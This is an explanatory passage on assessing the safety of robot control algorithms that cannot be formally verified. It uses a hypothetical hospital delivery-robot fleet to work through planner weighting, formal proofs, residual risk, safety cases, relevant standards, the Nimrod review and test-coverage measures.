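# Assessing the safety of robot control algorithms that cannot be formally verified

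## Controllers that cannot be proved safe

Assessing the safety of a robot control algorithm means estimating how often the robot will hurt someone and judging whether the evidence for that estimate is good enough to let the robot work among people. For some algorithms, that evidence includes a formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a written requirement in every case the model allows. Many robots run on software that has no such proof. Engineers tuned it by hand, or it plans by approximation, or it contains a neural network trained on examples. Such software is a heuristic controller, a control algorithm that usually works but has no proof that it always keeps the robot safe.

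Heuristic controllers can work well. One of the best known, the dynamic window approach, steered the robot RHINO among people at up to 95 centimetres per second, as Fox, Burgard and Thrun reported in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997). Robots still use versions of it. However, it is hard to quantify how well such controllers work.

A hypothetical hospital has 200 delivery robots. Each carries medicines and linen for 12 hours a day through corridors and lifts shared with patients, visitors and staff. The operator must show that the fleet causes fewer than 1 harmful contact with a person per 100,000 operating hours. The robots run for a combined 2,400 hours a day, so the fleet must average less than one such contact about every six weeks.

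### Sensing, planning and acting

A controller works in a loop that repeats after a fraction of a second. A laser scanner or camera measures what is nearby, software estimates where the robot is, a planner chooses the next movement, and the motors carry it out. Planning usually has two levels, as *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (2025) explains. A global planner draws a coarse route, treating the robot as a point, and a local planner simulates motion over a short horizon to find speeds the robot can reach. Other software manages the job as a whole. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robot testing, describes a restaurant robot whose top layer splits an order into tasks, while lower layers deal with blocked routes, navigation and the motors.

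Heuristics can enter at any level. In the hospital robot, the local planner scores possible speeds with hand-tuned weights. A rule-based state machine handles the errand. It is always in one of a few named states, such as "driving" or "waiting for lift", and switches between them when written conditions are met. A trained network could replace the local planner and turn sensor readings directly into speed commands.

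### How a weighted score picks a command

The hospital robot's local planner uses the dynamic window approach. Ten times a second it goes through the steps that Dobrevski and Skočaj (2024) set out in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*:

1. List the pairs of forward speed and turning speed that the robot can reach within the next cycle. This set is the "dynamic window".
2. Trace the arc that each pair would produce, and discard the pair if the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle on that arc.
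3. Score the pairs that remain.
4. Send the best-scoring pair to the motors.

The score is a weighted sum:

$$G = \alpha h + \beta c + \gamma v$$

Here $h$ measures how directly the robot would face its goal, $c$ is the clearance to the nearest obstacle along the arc, and $v$ is the forward speed, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An engineer picks the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Suppose the robot is crossing a lift lobby at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the limit Chur and colleagues give their restaurant robot. A patient with a walking frame is 2 metres ahead, looking at the floor and walking straight towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second. Clearance is capped at 4 metres, so a 2-metre gap scores 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three commands remain after step 2, and set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and $\gamma$ to 0.2.

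| Command | $h$ | $c$ | $v$ | Score if $\beta$ = 0.4 | Score if $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 0.8 m/s | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.20 | **1.05** |
| Straight on at 0.72 m/s | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Curve left at 0.72 m/s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.26** | 0.99 |

With $\beta$ at 0.4, the robot turns away. If an engineer lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, perhaps because the robot kept making wide detours around parked beds, the curve ranks last and the robot drives at the patient at full speed. The choice changes at $\beta$ = 0.25. Slowing down on the same line never scores highest, because clearance along the arc is the same at either speed and the speed term gives the faster command a higher score.

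The stopping test in step 2 should catch this, but it assumes the patient is stationary. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.32 metres to stop, and the planner adds 0.08 metres for the distance travelled in one cycle. The robot therefore starts to brake when the gap is 0.4 metres. It would stop 0.08 metres short of someone standing still, but this patient keeps walking, and the robot hits her about a third of a second after it starts to brake, while still moving at nearly half a metre per second.

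Both values of $\beta$ are plausible. Dobrevski and Skočaj tried every combination of weights from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on ten navigation tasks in each of 17 scanned indoor spaces. The best combination differed from space to space. Their rule of thumb is that $\alpha$ should be about two to ten times larger than the other two weights, and both settings in the table fit this rule.

Published settings are also hard to judge by eye. Nav2, a navigation package for the Robot Operating System (ROS), includes a planner of this family. The example settings in Nav2's *DWB Controller* give a weight of 32 to staying near the planned path and 0.02 to staying away from obstacles. The weights differ so much partly because the two quantities are measured in different units. The *dynamic window approach* page of Zhichao's Wiki gives the cost formula of an older ROS planner, where distance from the path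 is in metres and obstacle cost runs from 0 to 254. With Nav2's weights in that formula, the highest obstacle cost counts as much as straying 16 centimetres from the path.

The dynamic window approach is known to be weak around moving people. Dobrevski and Skočaj ran 1,700 simulated tasks in rooms where nothing else moved, and none of the planners built on the approach hit anything. When they added pedestrians, every method they tested had collisions. These results do not give a collision rate for a hospital, because the simulated pedestrians were much more aggressive than real ones and it was hard to tell who had run into whom. In *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach*, Missura and Bennewitz made the planner predict where moving objects would be, which sharply reduced collisions in simulation but did not eliminate them. They also dropped the stopping test. They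 argue that when every available command fails the test, as may happen if a child runs out after a ball, the planner should pick the least bad one. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the step that a safety proof could rely on.

### What a proof would need

A proof needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, a requirement precise enough to write as a formula, and a state space (the set of all situations the model can be in) that the proof tool can cover.

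*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) has all of these for a class of controllers inspired by the dynamic window approach. Its model combines the planner's choices with differential equations for the robot's motion, and lets obstacles move in any way below a known top speed $V$. One requirement, "passive safety", is that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving. The theorem prover can cover the whole infinite state space at once because it works with symbols instead of numbers.

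The weights drop out of this proof. Mitsch and colleagues left out the scoring step and proved that every command which passes the stopping test is safe, whichever one the score prefers. For stationary obstacles, and a robot that is already at top speed, their test requires a distance greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \varepsilon v$$

where $v$ is now the speed in metres per second, $b$ the braking power and $\varepsilon$ the longest reaction delay. For the hospital robot that is the same 0.4 metres. A person who walks towards the robot covers up to $V(\varepsilon + v/b)$ more while it reacts and brakes. For the patient with the frame the total comes to 0.94 metres, and for a nurse hurrying at 2 metres per second it is 2.2 metres. A proof has to hold for the nurse too. The robot would therefore have to drop below top speed whenever anyone was within 2.2 metres, which in a busy corridor is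 most of the time.

Even a finished proof rests on assumptions. In *Guaranteeing Functional Safety*, Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify most of the code that computes the area a vehicle sweeps while braking. A certification body approved the code for uses up to safety integrity level 3, which they call the highest level for safety at work. The guarantee holds if the speed readings stay within their error bounds, the vehicle brakes along a circle, and the compiler and hardware work as specified. It covers only static obstacles, and they thought it would be very challenging to detect and track people in a verifiable way.

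Proving the hospital's local planner safe still requires a usable model of how people move. The safety requirement and the proof technique already exist, but assuming a maximum speed high enough to cover everyone in the building makes the planner too conservative for the robot to do its job.

State machines have the easiest state space to check. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make about a million combinations, which a model checker (a program that explores every state a model can reach) can work through. When the checker finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there, which *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) notes as an advantage. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list many uses of model checking in robotics, from pilotless aircraft to an outdoor mobile robot. A model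 checker can prove that the robot stops whenever its "person near" flag is on, but whether the flag comes on when a person is near depends on the detector, which the model leaves out. The program may also differ from the model, and *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) lists the step from formal model to program code as one of the barriers to using these methods.

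Trained networks are the hardest controllers to prove safe. The one that Dobrevski and Skočaj built reads three laser scans of 90 distances each. Even if every distance could take only ten values, there would be $10^{270}$ possible inputs. Proof tools for networks can check that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest to compare these tools' speed and the size of problem they can handle. But the tools need a person to define the region, and nobody knows how to write down exactly which scans or images contain a patient with a walking frame. A trained network therefore lacks a precise requirement, as well as the model of people that the planner also lacks.

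Dobrevski and Skočaj partly avoid this problem. Their network only sets the weights of the score, and the stopping test still discards unsafe commands. In the rooms without pedestrians, their robot had no collisions, while a rival end-to-end network planner did.

### Unverified or unverifiable

Nobody has verified the hospital robot's planner, though it could be done. The manufacturer could obtain a proof of passive safety for the modelled motion by adopting the stricter stopping test, which would make the robot slower. It could also leave the planner unchanged and add a verified monitor to check each command. When a proof is achievable, going without one is the manufacturer's decision, and an assessor can ask the manufacturer to justify it.

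Present methods cannot prove that the whole robot will never harm anyone, because such a proof would have to cover the detector, the floor, the brakes and the behaviour of everyone in the building. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of scenarios to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and that networks with millions of parameters make the problem harder. It proposes that developers instead prove a limit on the probability of failure. Mitsch and colleagues also concede that a proof cannot show that its own model is realistic. Whether a controller can be verified therefore always depends on the requirement and on the tools available at the time.

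### Residual risk

If no proof covers every case, the assessor has to ask how often the bad cases occur. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a robot moving fast close to a person. The operating domain is the range of places, speeds, weather, people and tasks for which the makers intend the robot. For this fleet, it covers indoor corridors, lobbies and lifts, at up to 0.8 metres per second, among people who may be frail or distracted. A scenario is one concrete course of events within the operating domain, described by a set of parameters. In the lobby encounter, for example, these include the 2-metre gap and the two speeds. The operational profile gives the probability of each scenario in real use.

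Residual risk is the probability of harmful failure that remains, averaged over the operational profile. He and colleagues write it as an expected value:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$$

Here $P$ is the operational profile, and $f(x)$ equals 1 when scenario $x$ ends in harm and 0 otherwise. If the scenarios can be listed, $R$ is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful ones.

If each meeting between a robot and a person counts as one scenario, and a robot has 40 meetings an hour, then 100,000 hours contain 4 million scenarios, and $R$ must stay below 1 in 4 million to meet the hospital's target. Suppose the robot harms someone in 1 of every 100 meetings with a walker who is looking down, and never otherwise. On a ward for elderly patients, where such walkers make up 1 meeting in 1,000, $R$ is 1 in 100,000, which is forty times the limit. The same software would meet the target in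 a laboratory wing where such walkers make up only 1 meeting in 100,000, because $R$ there is 1 in 10 million.

The profile also depends on the robot, and He and colleagues include the robot's own dynamics in the distribution of scenarios. For example, a planner that keeps close to the wall will meet more people stepping out of doorways. A profile recorded with an earlier version of the software may therefore be wrong for the current one.

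An assessor cannot determine $R$ from the code alone and has to combine several kinds of evidence. Scenario tests put the robot, real or simulated, through chosen situations and record which ones end badly. Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the controller breaks a safety requirement. Matched runs in the simulator and on the floor measure the simulation gap, the difference between the controller's behavior in simulation and the physical robot's behavior. Operating hours, and the failures that occur in them, put an upper limit on the failure rate. A runtime monitor is a separate component that intervenes when the robot is about to break a safety condition, and its logs show how often the planner made this necessary. Staged deployment supplies incident reports from a few robots before the rest start work. Proofs of individual parts, such as the stopping test, rule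 out some causes of failure. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the fleet is acceptably safe for its stated use.

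## Stating the safety claim and building the safety case

The hospital's target of fewer than 1 harmful contact per 100,000 operating hours is still too vague to test because it does not specify which contacts are harmful, which hours count or where the robots are working. An assessor first specifies these, starting from the hazards, and then builds the argument that the fleet meets the target.

### Listing the hazards

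A common way to find hazards is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). People who know the machine and the workplace ask, for each function, what would happen if it came too late, too strongly, in the wrong place or not at all. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) applies this method to a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure the eyes, and then rates the hazards by likelihood and severity. In one critical case, the robot is changing rows and fails to detect a person walking into the danger zone.

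One function of the hospital robot is "stop for a person". If the robot stops too late, it collides with the patient and her walking frame in the lobby. If it stops in the wrong place, it may block a doorway and delay a resuscitation team. That delay could kill a patient without any contact, so the fleet's target does not cover it and the hospital needs a separate claim.

The ratings decide how much evidence each hazard needs. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults in electronics, rates a hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and its controllability, as Salako and Muhammad explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Controllability means how easily the people involved can still avoid the harm. It is poor for the patient with the frame, because she is looking at the floor and could not step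 aside quickly even if she looked up.

### Bounding the operating domain

Narrowing the operating domain is the easiest way to remove a hazard, but it is open to abuse. To prevent this, the scope text of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a developer who excludes a difficult condition to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk (UL, 2023). In one of its examples, a vehicle that should never drive in snow may still encounter snow that nobody forecast, so its developer must show that it can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to be an acceptable risk.

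Wet floors are the hospital's equivalent. If a wet floor halves the robot's maximum deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at top speed doubles from 0.32 to 0.64 metres, but the planner still starts to brake at a gap of 0.4 metres. The robot would then hit a stationary person at nearly 0.5 metres per second. Forbidding wet floors in the manual does not prevent this. The manufacturer has to show how the robots will stay off wet floors, for example because cleaners close the corridor on the fleet's map, and estimate how often a cleaner will forget to do this.

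### Turning a hazard into a requirement

"Moving fast close to a person" can be tested only once "fast" and "close" have numbers, and the standards supply only some of them. ISO's 2024 draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the figure has to come from the risk assessment. For industrial robots, ISO 10218 caps the "reduced speed" setting at 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The hospital robot's top speed is more than three times that limit.

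Suppose the manufacturer borrows the industrial figure and claims that when a person ahead comes within 1 metre, the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second or less within 0.65 seconds, and stops if the gap keeps closing. The deadline allows one planning cycle of 0.1 seconds and 0.55 seconds of braking. This is just enough for the patient who walks towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second. She and the robot together cover 0.94 metres before it stops, which leaves 6 centimetres between them. A nurse hurrying towards the robot at 2 metres per second would reach it in less than 0.4 seconds, while it was still moving at about half a metre per second.

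The speed requirement therefore cannot prevent every contact, and the robot needs a second requirement that limits the force. For a robot of mass $m$ and speed $v$, with a bumper that gives way over a distance $d$, the average force on a person who cannot move is

$$F = \frac{mv^2}{2d}$$

if the motors are off. A 60-kilogram robot with 5 centimetres of padding would press with about 380 newtons at top speed and 38 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. The peak is higher than the average, so somebody has to measure it. ISO 10218 sets separate limits for a body part that the robot clamps and one that it only pushes away, IBF Solutions explain, and for pressure at sharp edges as well as force over large areas. Limits for factory workers may still be too high for patients. The 2024 draft of the service-robot standard has a similar warning about its reference data on how fast people approach machines,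 which may not suit elderly people and children.

Adam and colleagues let the required response depend on who the person is. When their robot detects someone in the outermost of three zones, it sounds an alert, and it also slows down if the person is untrained. In the innermost zone, it stops and turns off the lamp for anyone. A hospital robot could similarly treat staff and patients differently, which would avoid many stops but make safety depend on telling them apart. The simpler requirement avoids this dependence by treating everyone as a patient.

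The word "harmful" also needs a definition, because a light brush against someone's coat is usually harmless but may topple a person with poor balance. A workable rule is to count a contact as harmful if it exceeds the force limit, or if the person falls or needs treatment.

### Hours, miles or meetings

A rate needs a unit of exposure. Salako and Muhammad distinguish software that runs continuously, whose failures are naturally counted per hour, from safety functions that act when called upon, whose failures are naturally counted per demand. For the hospital planner, a demand is one meeting with a person, so the target is 1 harmful contact in 4 million meetings.

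Rates per hour, per mile and per meeting can all mislead. Hours include the time a robot spends waiting for a lift. If half the fleet's hours are waiting time, a rate of 1 per 100,000 operating hours is 2 per 100,000 hours of driving. Slowing the robots to half speed might halve the hourly rate, but if each delivery then takes twice as long, patients face the same risk per delivery. Using miles would correct for waiting, but a mile in an empty service tunnel would count the same as a mile in a crowded ward. Meetings measure exposure to the hazard most directly, but counting them requires a rule for when a meeting begins, and a detector that misses a person will also fail to count the meeting.

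The hospital can keep the top-level target in hours, which the operator logs reliably, and use meetings as the unit when it tests the planner. The assessor then has to check the assumed rate of 40 meetings an hour on each ward.

### Setting the tolerable rate

The target allows the fleet almost nine harmful contacts a year, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The scope of UL 4600 excludes the question of what risk society accepts. A figure for acceptable risk usually comes from one of three sources.

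One is human performance. China's new mandatory standard for automated driving requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, as SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports. The hospital could compare its robots with porters who push trolleys. Suppose the porters' incident book lists 12 harmful contacts in 600,000 working hours, or 2 per 100,000. This recorded rate is twice the robots' target. But with only 12 events, the 95 percent interval for the porters' true rate runs from about 1.0 to 3.5 per 100,000, so robots that only just met the target might be no safer than the porters. Including unreported incidents would raise the porters' rate. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt, for instance if the robots hit fewer visitors but more patients with walking frames.

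The safety case can also compare the robot with an existing machine. Railway engineers in France have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. If the hospital already had carts that follow a magnetic strip, their safety record would come from the same building and incident book. However, such carts usually keep to service corridors, so their record may not cover the people a robot would encounter in wards and public lifts.

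The third source is a figure in a standard. Standards for control systems grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, using either a performance level (PL) from a to e or a safety integrity level (SIL). IBF Solutions lists PL d or SIL 2 as the default for a robot's protective stop, which corresponds to less than 1 dangerous failure per million hours. This is ten times stricter than the hospital's target, but it covers only failures of the stop function itself. In the lobby collision, every part works as designed and the planner still steers the robot into the patient, so the event would not count.

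A human baseline is the easiest of the three to defend to the public. It is also the most relevant for a heuristic controller because it includes injuries from any cause, but it is only as accurate as the incident book. The hospital would do best to set its target at the lower end of the interval for the porters' injury rate and to use the standard's figure only for the stop function.

### Claims, argument and evidence

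Once the claim is fixed, the developer builds the safety case that supports it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a widely used notation with three kinds of element in their collection of templates for autonomous systems. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim. A claim without support is an assumption and must be shown as one. Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative, represents much the same content with different symbols.

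The templates allow only a few kinds of step. "The robots are safe" is too vague to support directly, so the first step, concretion, replaces it with a precise claim. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one, for example from the robot in the test hall to the 200 in the hospital. Calculation derives one value from others. Each step needs a side claim that explains why it is valid, and weak arguments often fail at this side claim. For example, the test-hall robot may not be equivalent to the hospital robots if its brake pads are newer.

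A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recorded collision when the claim is that the planner never hits anyone. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as finding that the recorder was switched off for a month.

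The hospital's top claim might be: "In the corridors, lobbies and lifts of this hospital, the 200 robots running the current software cause fewer than 1 harmful contact per 100,000 operating hours." Four claims support it. In the table, a "breach" means that the planner's commands would break the speed requirement if nothing intervened.

| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs | One defeater |
|---|---|---|
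| A. Every harmful contact begins with a breach. | Hazard study with nurses, porters and cleaners; incident reports from other hospitals | A patient leans on a parked robot, which moves off slowly, and she falls. |
| B. The planner causes fewer than 1 breach per 1,000 hours. | Scenario tests, automated searches for failures, logged hours on the wards | The simulated pedestrians step aside, and real patients with frames do not. |
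| C. At most 1 breach in 100 ends in a harmful contact. | Deliberately induced breaches, brake tests, measured bumper forces | The runtime monitor and the planner use the same laser scanner. |
| D. The fleet works under the conditions in which B and C were measured. | Software version records, floor inspections, counts of people on each ward | A new ward for elderly patients opens after the tests. |

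The argument that joins them is a calculation:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is useful because a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours takes far fewer operating hours to support than a rate of 1 per 100,000. This reduction depends on claim C, so the defeater for that claim matters. Suppose that in 1 breach out of 10, the scanner misses a person and the planner therefore does not slow down. The monitor reads the same scanner, so it also misses the person and does nothing. If all of these breaches end in harm, the rate of harm is at least 1 per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit, even if the monitor prevents harm in every other breach. The manufacturer could address the defeater by giving the monitor its own sensor, but would then have to test whether both sensors miss the same people.

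The defeater for claim A rebuts it. The slow departure obeys the speed requirement, so the claim is false as it stands. The manufacturer needs a new requirement, perhaps that the robot must not move while anything presses on its lid, and has to look again for other harms that can occur without breaching a requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a case to grow in this way, as its developers add claims and evidence to deal with each defeater.

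### What the standards require

No standard in this field demands a proof for the whole controller. They differ in what they accept instead.

ISO 10218, for industrial robots, relies mainly on safety functions that surround the controller. The evidence therefore consists of failure data for those functions and measured contact forces, and the planner they surround can be heuristic. The February 2025 edition replaced a nearly uniform demand for PL d with a default level for each function, such as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the speed limit. A designer can depart from a default by doing a more thorough risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the European Union listed the standard on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to conform to the EU's machinery law. The United States has its own version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which ANSI describes as harmonised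 with the ISO text.

ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, fits the hospital robot more closely. The 2024 draft of its new edition covers professional service robots up to 20 kilometres per hour but excludes medical devices and driverless industrial trucks, so the manufacturer first has to establish that a robot carrying medicines is neither. The draft grades safety functions by the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. It adds clauses on working with lifts and example methods for evaluating lift boarding and braking distance. It also treats "autonomous decisions and actions" separately, with design measures, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. In June 2026 the project page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the revision, which will replace the 2014 edition, as a final draft awaiting approval.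 Intertek, a testing company, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A manufacturer should confirm which edition applies on the date of its assessment.

Legged robots have no finished international standard. Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing, as IEEE (2025) notes in a report on humanoids. A protective stop that cuts the power makes a wheeled robot safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone. In proposing a new standard, ISO pointed out that the existing ones left a gap for self-balancing industrial robots. The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to its project page. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will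 not apply to a humanoid on a hospital ward. Until it is finished, a manufacturer has no settled list of evidence to produce and must argue from its own risk assessment. China plans mandatory rules for humanoids. From 3 to 9 December 2026, its industry ministry is inviting comments on proposals to write standards for their ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety, among others, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* ("China plans a standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots").

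Standards for automated vehicles deal more directly with controllers that work as designed and still do harm. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses "functional insufficiencies", such as when a fault-free detector does not recognise a person behind a walking frame. Salako and Muhammad explain that it requires an argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, supported by design measures, verification and validation, and activities that continue during operation. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components built with AI and gives guidance on making convincing safety claims for them. It would be the natural guide if a trained network replaced the hospital robot's planner, although both documents formally apply only to road vehicles.

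UL 4600 requires a complete safety case but lets the developer choose the methods. It lists many topics the case must cover, such as misleading sensor data, inaccurate simulation models and human error. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026. Its scope describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so conformity with UL 4600 does not establish that the safety argument is correct.

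China's standard, GB 44721-2026, is the most prescriptive about who checks a system's safety. It appeared on 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and goods vehicles that drive themselves under some or most conditions. SESEC describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety dossier, and confirmatory tests by a third party. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also run simulations, closed-site tests and road tests during development. A developer with a weak safety argument therefore has to get past an auditor and a tester who did not write it. ISO 10218 and UL 4600 are more useful to the hospital for content, but the manufacturer would do well to copy this arrangement.

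### Putting a number on confidence

An auditor who has read the hospital's case may want to know how far to trust it as a whole. Suppose she is 95 percent sure of each of the claims A to D. The top claim follows if all four are true, so it can be false only if at least one of them is. The chance of that is no greater than the sum of the separate doubts:

$$P(\text{top claim false}) \le 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20$$

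She can therefore be at least 80 percent sure of the top claim. The figure is 81 percent if the four doubts are independent, and 95 percent if they all have one cause, so that the claims are either all true or all false. The bound weakens quickly as a case grows. If she is 99 percent sure of each of 40 claims, the bound is only 60 percent.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use this sum of doubts in Assurance 2.0, their programme for making safety cases more rigorous. Developers must first answer every known defeater and show that the conclusion follows from the premises. They use probabilities only after that, to help show where doubt remains. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues are cautious about the numbers. They call the "calculus of confidence" "very much a research topic" and expect that in many cases assessors will simply judge whether the remaining doubts still matter.

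Other researchers build a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, and use it to update their confidence in each claim as evidence arrives. Unlike the simple sum, the network can represent causes that several claims share. Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed a small one in 2007, for an argument that combined testing with verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line of argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. With other settings, adding an entirely favourable second line made the conclusion less credible. This can be reasonable. If the hospital's contact sensors report nothing for a year, the robots may be very safe or the sensors may be broken, and each further month without a report makes both explanations more likely.

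Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every technique could give implausible results. For example, if an auditor is 99 percent sure of claims A, B and D but only 10 percent sure of C, averaging gives 77 percent confidence, even though the argument needs C and should convince nobody. Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors had mostly offered examples where their technique gave a sensible answer, with little evidence that it would work in practice. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

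The sum of doubts is a theorem of probability, so it avoids the averaging error, but the auditor lacks evidence for one of its inputs. She can base her confidence in claim B on logged hours and test results. She has nothing comparable for claim A, because nobody has recorded how often hazard lists of this kind have turned out to be complete. Her 95 percent confidence in claim A is therefore an opinion, and the total of 80 percent is no better founded.

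A confidence figure also leaves out how high the risk would be if the claim were false. Residual risk is an average over all the possibilities, so it must include that one. A 20 percent chance that the shared scanner makes the true rate 10 per 100,000 hours alone adds 2 per 100,000 hours, which is twice the target. The critics are right that a calculated confidence should not decide whether the fleet starts work, but a rough calculation is still useful because it shows that claim C most needs attention.

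### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss, published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

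Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct and ignited. Decades-old design changes had created the danger, and the safety case was the best opportunity to find it. The people who worked on it largely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems handed the work over with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open and more than 30 percent unclassified, and did not tell its customer these figures. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work without proper scrutiny. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

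The authors began with the conclusion and collected support for it, so a better notation would not have helped much. They believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for years without this fire, although the conditions for the fire had been present the whole time. The hospital robot's manufacturer could make the same mistake with a planner that has run for years in warehouses.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short, easy to understand and under the control of the people who operate the equipment. The hospital's ward managers and the engineers who maintain the robots should therefore help to write the case. Before the first robot enters a ward, the operator should also know how many hazards remain unresolved and who has accepted each one.

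## Choosing test scenarios and measuring what they cover

Claim B in the hospital's safety case is that the planner causes fewer than 1 breach of the speed requirement per 1,000 hours. This claim depends partly on scenario tests. The planner could pass thousands of them and still hit the patient in the lobby if no test includes a person walking towards the robot while looking at the floor. A tester therefore has to choose the scenarios and measure what they leave out. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, combinations or code that the tests have exercised.

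### Where scenarios come from

Testers usually start with the hazard list, because each entry already describes a way the robot could hurt someone. But the list leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a courier robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up, predicting that it will stop on the grass before it reaches a crowd of children. The grass is covered with snow, which the designers never considered, and the robot keeps sliding.

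Operating logs record what happens and how often, so they are the best source for the operational profile. But a log of 100,000 meetings will probably not contain an event that occurs once in 4 million. Logs also record how people reacted to the old software. If a new planner passes closer to people, a replayed pedestrian still follows the recorded path instead of stepping aside.

Experts can design scenarios that no log contains. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, describe two people carrying a large pane of glass down a hallway. A courier robot detects the people but not the glass, and tries to drive between them. However, the sets of scenarios that experts design are usually small. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, also warn that testers may share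 the programmers' wrong assumptions, which would leave gaps in the tests where the program has faults.

However many scenarios a program generates, whether at random or by searching for difficult cases, they all stay within the rules that somebody wrote for it. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 32,000 roads generated to test whether a simulated car stays in its lane. None of the roads has an intersection or a roundabout, because the generators came from a competition that did not allow roads to cross themselves.

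### Code coverage

The oldest measures show how much of the program the tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome of its decision by itself. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical software.

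Full code coverage is useful for the hospital robot's state machine. Without it, the code for a jammed lift door might run for the first time with a patient in the lift. Coverage is much less informative for the planner, which lists, filters and scores commands in the same way every time, so one trip past a few parked beds runs nearly all of its code. The robot hits the patient because the planner has no code to account for her movement, and a coverage tool does not detect missing code.

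Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in safety-critical work "extremely flimsy" and think relying on MC/DC is justifiable only as one part of a broader safety effort. Robotics researchers seldom write about testing based on code structure. Chur and colleagues found 2 papers on it, compared with 47 that derive tests from a robot's specified or visible behaviour.

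### Covering combinations of factors

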